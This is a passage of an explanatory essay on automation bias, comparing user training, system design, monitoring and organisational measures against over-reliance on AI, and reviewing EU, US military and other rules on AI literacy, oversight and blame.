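One argument for informing users is that a person usually makes the final decision. In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023) argue that military operators should learn what an AI system can and can't do and how people come to trust machines too much. The three, two of them serving US officers at the time, take military aviation as their model because aircrews train year-round on every aspect of an aircraft. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin likewise describe automation bias as primarily a human-factors and training issue.

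The best argument for this view is that training can cover situations that no designer foresaw. A chatbot takes questions on any subject, and someone using it at home has no employer to set procedures for her. But Christianson and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that research has repeatedly proven that awareness training helps. In Skitka's flight simulator, such training reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed, but they still followed many. Besides training, Christianson and colleagues want armed forces to monitor operators' performance and to introduce AI gradually.

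Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the U.S. Digital Service, puts design first. Writing in Military Times in 2026, he called a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions "a design failure". His example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often stopped with a poorly explained error message, and operators had to press P to continue, some of them dozens or hundreds of times a day. The machine, whose software had serious faults, gave six patients overdoses, three of them fatal. In one case an operator restarted it several times without knowing that each restart delivered another overdose. Telling operators that the machine could fail would have helped little, because the messages didn't show which stops were dangerous.

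Knowing about a danger may not be enough to keep users safe, even when the danger is obvious. Few people could have known more about the limits of Tesla's Autopilot than Jon McNeill, the company's president in 2016. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote an email in which he admitted missing exits while testing it because he was immersed in emails and calls, and added, "I know, I know, not a recommended use".

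Safer designs can also lead people to behave less safely. Christianson and colleagues cite research in which drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to other vehicles than drivers without them. Later work found that the link between safety features and risk-taking was more complicated than early studies had claimed, so this is a reason to test designs on real users rather than to prefer training.

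Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita think that automation bias comes from users, technical design and organisations. They recommend that users meet qualification standards, that makers keep designs consistent and explain any departures to existing users, and that organisations review their policies as the technology changes. Their main evidence on organisations is that the US Army and Navy ran very similar missile-defence systems, Patriot and AEGIS, under very different rules.

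Only an organisation can give its staff time to check AI output. An employer that sends a worker more AI drafts than she can check has in effect decided that some will go unchecked, however well it has trained her. It could send her fewer drafts, or use a case-specific cue to select the most doubtful ones for her to check.

Procedures may not improve safety, though. A second crew member made no difference in Skitka's simulator. According to The Straits Times, Amazon requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. That will help if the senior engineers have time to read the code and can find errors in it.

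### The hierarchy of controls

Workplace safety specialists put training and warnings near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls, their ranking of ways to deal with a hazard.

| Type of control | Toxic solvent in a factory | AI advice on drug doses |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using solvents | Don't use AI to suggest doses |
| Substitution | Use a less toxic solvent | Use a more accurate system |
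| Engineering | Enclose the machine and extract the fumes | Block any dose above a set maximum |
| Administrative | Train workers, put up warnings, shorten shifts | Train doctors, display warnings, require a second check |
| Protective equipment | Give workers respirators | No close equivalent |

The hierarchy of controls ranks engineering controls above administrative ones because an extractor fan protects even a worker who has forgotten her training, while a warning sign protects only people who notice and follow it every time. Extra staff and second checks are administrative controls, as training is, so the hierarchy does not rank them above training.

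An invented example shows what the ranking implies for AI advice. Suppose a system suggests 1,000 doses and gets 20 wrong, and doctors follow 12 of the wrong ones. Training reduces the number of wrong doses they follow by a third, about as much as teaching students about automation bias did in Skitka's experiment. A limit in the software blocks 15 of the 20 wrong doses before any doctor sees them.

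| Safeguard | Wrong doses that doctors see | Wrong doses that doctors follow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 12 |
| Training | 20 | 8 |
| Dose limit | 5 | 3 |
| Both | 5 | 2 |

The limit prevents more errors than the training, but training still helps with the errors that get past it. A limit can also block a correct dose for an unusual patient. It would not have helped the man who took ibuprofen with warfarin, because the chatbot gave him the standard adult dose. Another design change, having the chatbot ask about his other medicines before answering, would have protected him even if he knew nothing about chatbots.

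The hierarchy fits AI advice less well than solvents. A factory loses nothing by extracting toxic fumes, but the same AI system produces both right and wrong advice, so eliminating the wrong advice also eliminates the right advice. Banning the language model in the Lahore trial would have denied trained physicians a large gain in their scores.

People can also undo part of the benefit of substituting a more accurate system by checking its output less. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Substituting a less toxic solvent has less of this problem, because a worker's lungs don't become less protective when the solvent is safer.

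Engineering controls need a rule for detecting the hazard. Software can detect a dose above the maximum, but no simple rule can detect a wrong reading of a contract clause. Where no such rule exists, designers can make errors easier to see or use cognitive forcing to make users think first. Cognitive forcing still relies on the user, who may miss the error anyway.

Aviation shows that an engineering control can itself create a hazard. Airbus aircraft have hard limits that stop pilots from damaging the plane or losing control of it. Boeing aircraft let pilots override the equivalent limits. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita judge that both approaches work well when the maker applies them consistently and explains them to pilots. Boeing departed from its own approach with the 737 Max, whose software could push the nose down automatically. Christianson and colleagues write that Boeing used the software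 to make the plane handle like older 737s, so that airlines could avoid costly retraining. Boeing did not explain the change well to pilots. In 2018 and 2019, false sensor readings led the software to force two planes into repeated dives, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

Investigators found that pilots had not responded as Boeing had assumed. The company had treated their reactions as part of the safety system but had told them too little about the software they had to react to. Informing people is part of engineering any system that relies on them to step in when it fails.

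### Monitoring the driver

The main alternative to teaching drivers is to have the car monitor them. A sensor detects whether the driver is holding the steering wheel, or a camera tracks where she is looking. If she seems inattentive, the car displays an alert, then usually adds a sound, and may eventually switch off the automation.

Early monitoring left serious gaps. In the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, later examined nearly 1,000 crashes in which Autopilot was reportedly in use. It found that foreseeable driver misuse had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes, and concluded that Autopilot's design was "not sufficient to maintain drivers' engagement".

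In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles and sent them a software update. The update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on Autosteer, the steering function, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla provided a written summary, which drivers could skip, but no training. Drivers could also ignore some of the new safety features. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update had worked, which was still unclear when Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita published their analysis that November.

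The 13 fatal crashes show that weak monitoring failed to prevent some misuse, but not how many crashes the alerts prevented, because NHTSA didn't count the times an alert made a driver look up in time. Tesla could have made a comparison possible by sending the update to a random half of the cars first.

Better cameras would solve only part of the problem, since many drivers in the Volvo experiments hit the object while looking straight at it. Drivers could also learn to ignore true alerts if false ones are frequent. Suppose a driver is inattentive 5% of the time and the car checks her at regular intervals. If it detects 90% of her lapses but wrongly flags 10% of the moments when she is paying attention, about two thirds of its alerts will be false (0.095 ÷ 0.14).

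Software could similarly monitor users of AI advice, for example by recording whether a doctor opened the scan before she accepted the AI's reading. An employer could then see which staff accepted the AI's advice without looking at the evidence. But users can open the evidence without understanding it. In the life-support simulation, some students opened every reading they needed to refute a false diagnosis and still accepted it.

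### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and on deployers, which use them at work. Article 4 originally required both to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty from 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures to "support the development" of their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The stated reason is that strict duties would not suit every organisation and would burden smaller firms in particular.

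A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the new duty an "obligation of means", a legal duty to make an effort, and notes that it isn't purely voluntary. An employer that runs a suitable course has probably complied even if some of its staff learn little. The change may matter less for safety than it seems, since researchers have not established that a given level of AI literacy leads people to rely on AI appropriately, and existing tests of AI literacy can be very unreliable.

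Articles 13 and 14 go further, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring or lending. Article 13 requires providers to give deployers clear and complete instructions. Article 14 requires providers to build systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deploying organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act therefore relies on design and organisation as well as training.

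These high-risk duties don't apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, explains that the new regulation delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Once the duties apply, a company could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching them.

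Many people who rely on AI fall outside these rules. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the clauses that exclude military systems and exempt people who use AI for purely personal purposes from deployers' duties. For AI in cars, the EU relies mainly on separate vehicle rules. The man with the sore back also has no right to instructions under Articles 4 and 13.

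There are separate commitments for military AI, such as the 2023 Political Declaration, which isn't legally binding. The clause that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote says that states "should ensure" that people who use military AI or approve its use have enough training to understand its capabilities and limits, make judgements that fit the context and mitigate the risk of automation bias. A provisional text from the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, dated May 2025, calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

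The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires the military services to train operators and commanders in what a weapon system's autonomous functions can and can't do under realistic conditions, and to certify that operators have had this training. Controls and displays must also make sense to trained operators. The aim is for people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that this phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level depends on the circumstances.

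The directive may soon change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. That deadline passed by the end of September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early October. The directive covers weapon systems, and Just Security's analysis finds it unclear how it would apply to AI that plans operations or advises commanders. A chatbot that helps an analyst write an intelligence report is even further removed from weapon systems.

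| Rule | Duty | Result or effort? | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Support the AI literacy of staff | Effort | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Supply clear, complete instructions | A result for the document, but not for what readers understand | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Build systems that people can oversee | A result for the design, but not for how well people oversee it | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
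| Political Declaration | Train personnel to understand military AI sufficiently | A result (sufficient understanding), but not binding | Endorsed by nearly 60 countries |
| Directive 3000.09 | Train operators and certify their training | A result for the training, but not for operators' later decisions | Apparently in force, with an update ordered |

None of these duties requires anyone to show that informed users follow fewer wrong outputs or accept more right ones. Regulators could require the provider of a high-risk system to test it on typical users and publish how often they follow wrong outputs and how often they accept right ones. The tests would also show when good instructions had failed to make up for a confusing design.

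### Blame and the right to know

Disclosure can shift blame to the user. In a 2019 passage that The Straits Times quotes, Madeleine Clare Elish described the human in a complex automated system as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish worries that an operator can end up absorbing the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails, even if the operator had little control over it.

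If a chatbot's on-screen notice tells users to check important information, the developer could answer a complaint by saying that the user didn't check. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe something similar in American road safety, where officials and reporters often say that human error alone causes 94% of crashes. Someone who believes that has little reason to ask whether a different car or road would have prevented a crash.

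People can also be blamed for a machine's errors without having relied on it too much. The UK's Post Office prosecuted 736 branch managers because a faulty accounting system, which did not use AI, showed money missing. It was the Post Office that trusted the system, despite substantial evidence that it was wrong.

Users can fairly be blamed for following an error only if they knew enough to suspect it, could have found it, had time to look, and had the authority to act on what they found. McNeill met all these conditions when he read emails at the wheel. The commanders in the Chinese ship case apparently had no reason to suspect an AI error, and Israeli analysts with only seconds for each target would have had no time to look for one.

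Employers can make their staff responsible and still support them. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance, in effect since September 2026, under which software developers remain fully accountable for code they produce with AI. The guidance also requires teams to record which models they used and to have a person review AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Whether this is fair will depend on whether developers get enough time for the reviews.

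The strongest reply to the worry about blame is that people may have a right to know a system's limits even if knowing them doesn't change what they do. Surgeons must tell patients about the risks of an operation even if nearly all of them go ahead. The information lets a patient refuse, choose another surgeon or complain afterwards, and someone who knows that a bank uses AI to judge loan applications has similar choices. The AI Act recognises part of this right for people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems, many of whom will never have used the systems themselves. According to *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an online edition of the amended law, they can obtain an explanation and complain to a regulator.

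Users' right to know about a risk doesn't make them responsible for it. A developer can owe its users both a warning and a safer product. If warnings released developers from blame, developers would have a reason to publish long lists of risks instead of fixing them, and little reason to care whether anyone understood the lists.

Developers can meet users' right to know by making the full information about a system's limits easy to find and understand, even though few people will ever look for it. They don't have to interrupt users with every known limit. A prominent general warning can make users reject good advice, so developers should decide what to show on the screen based on how it affects users' decisions.
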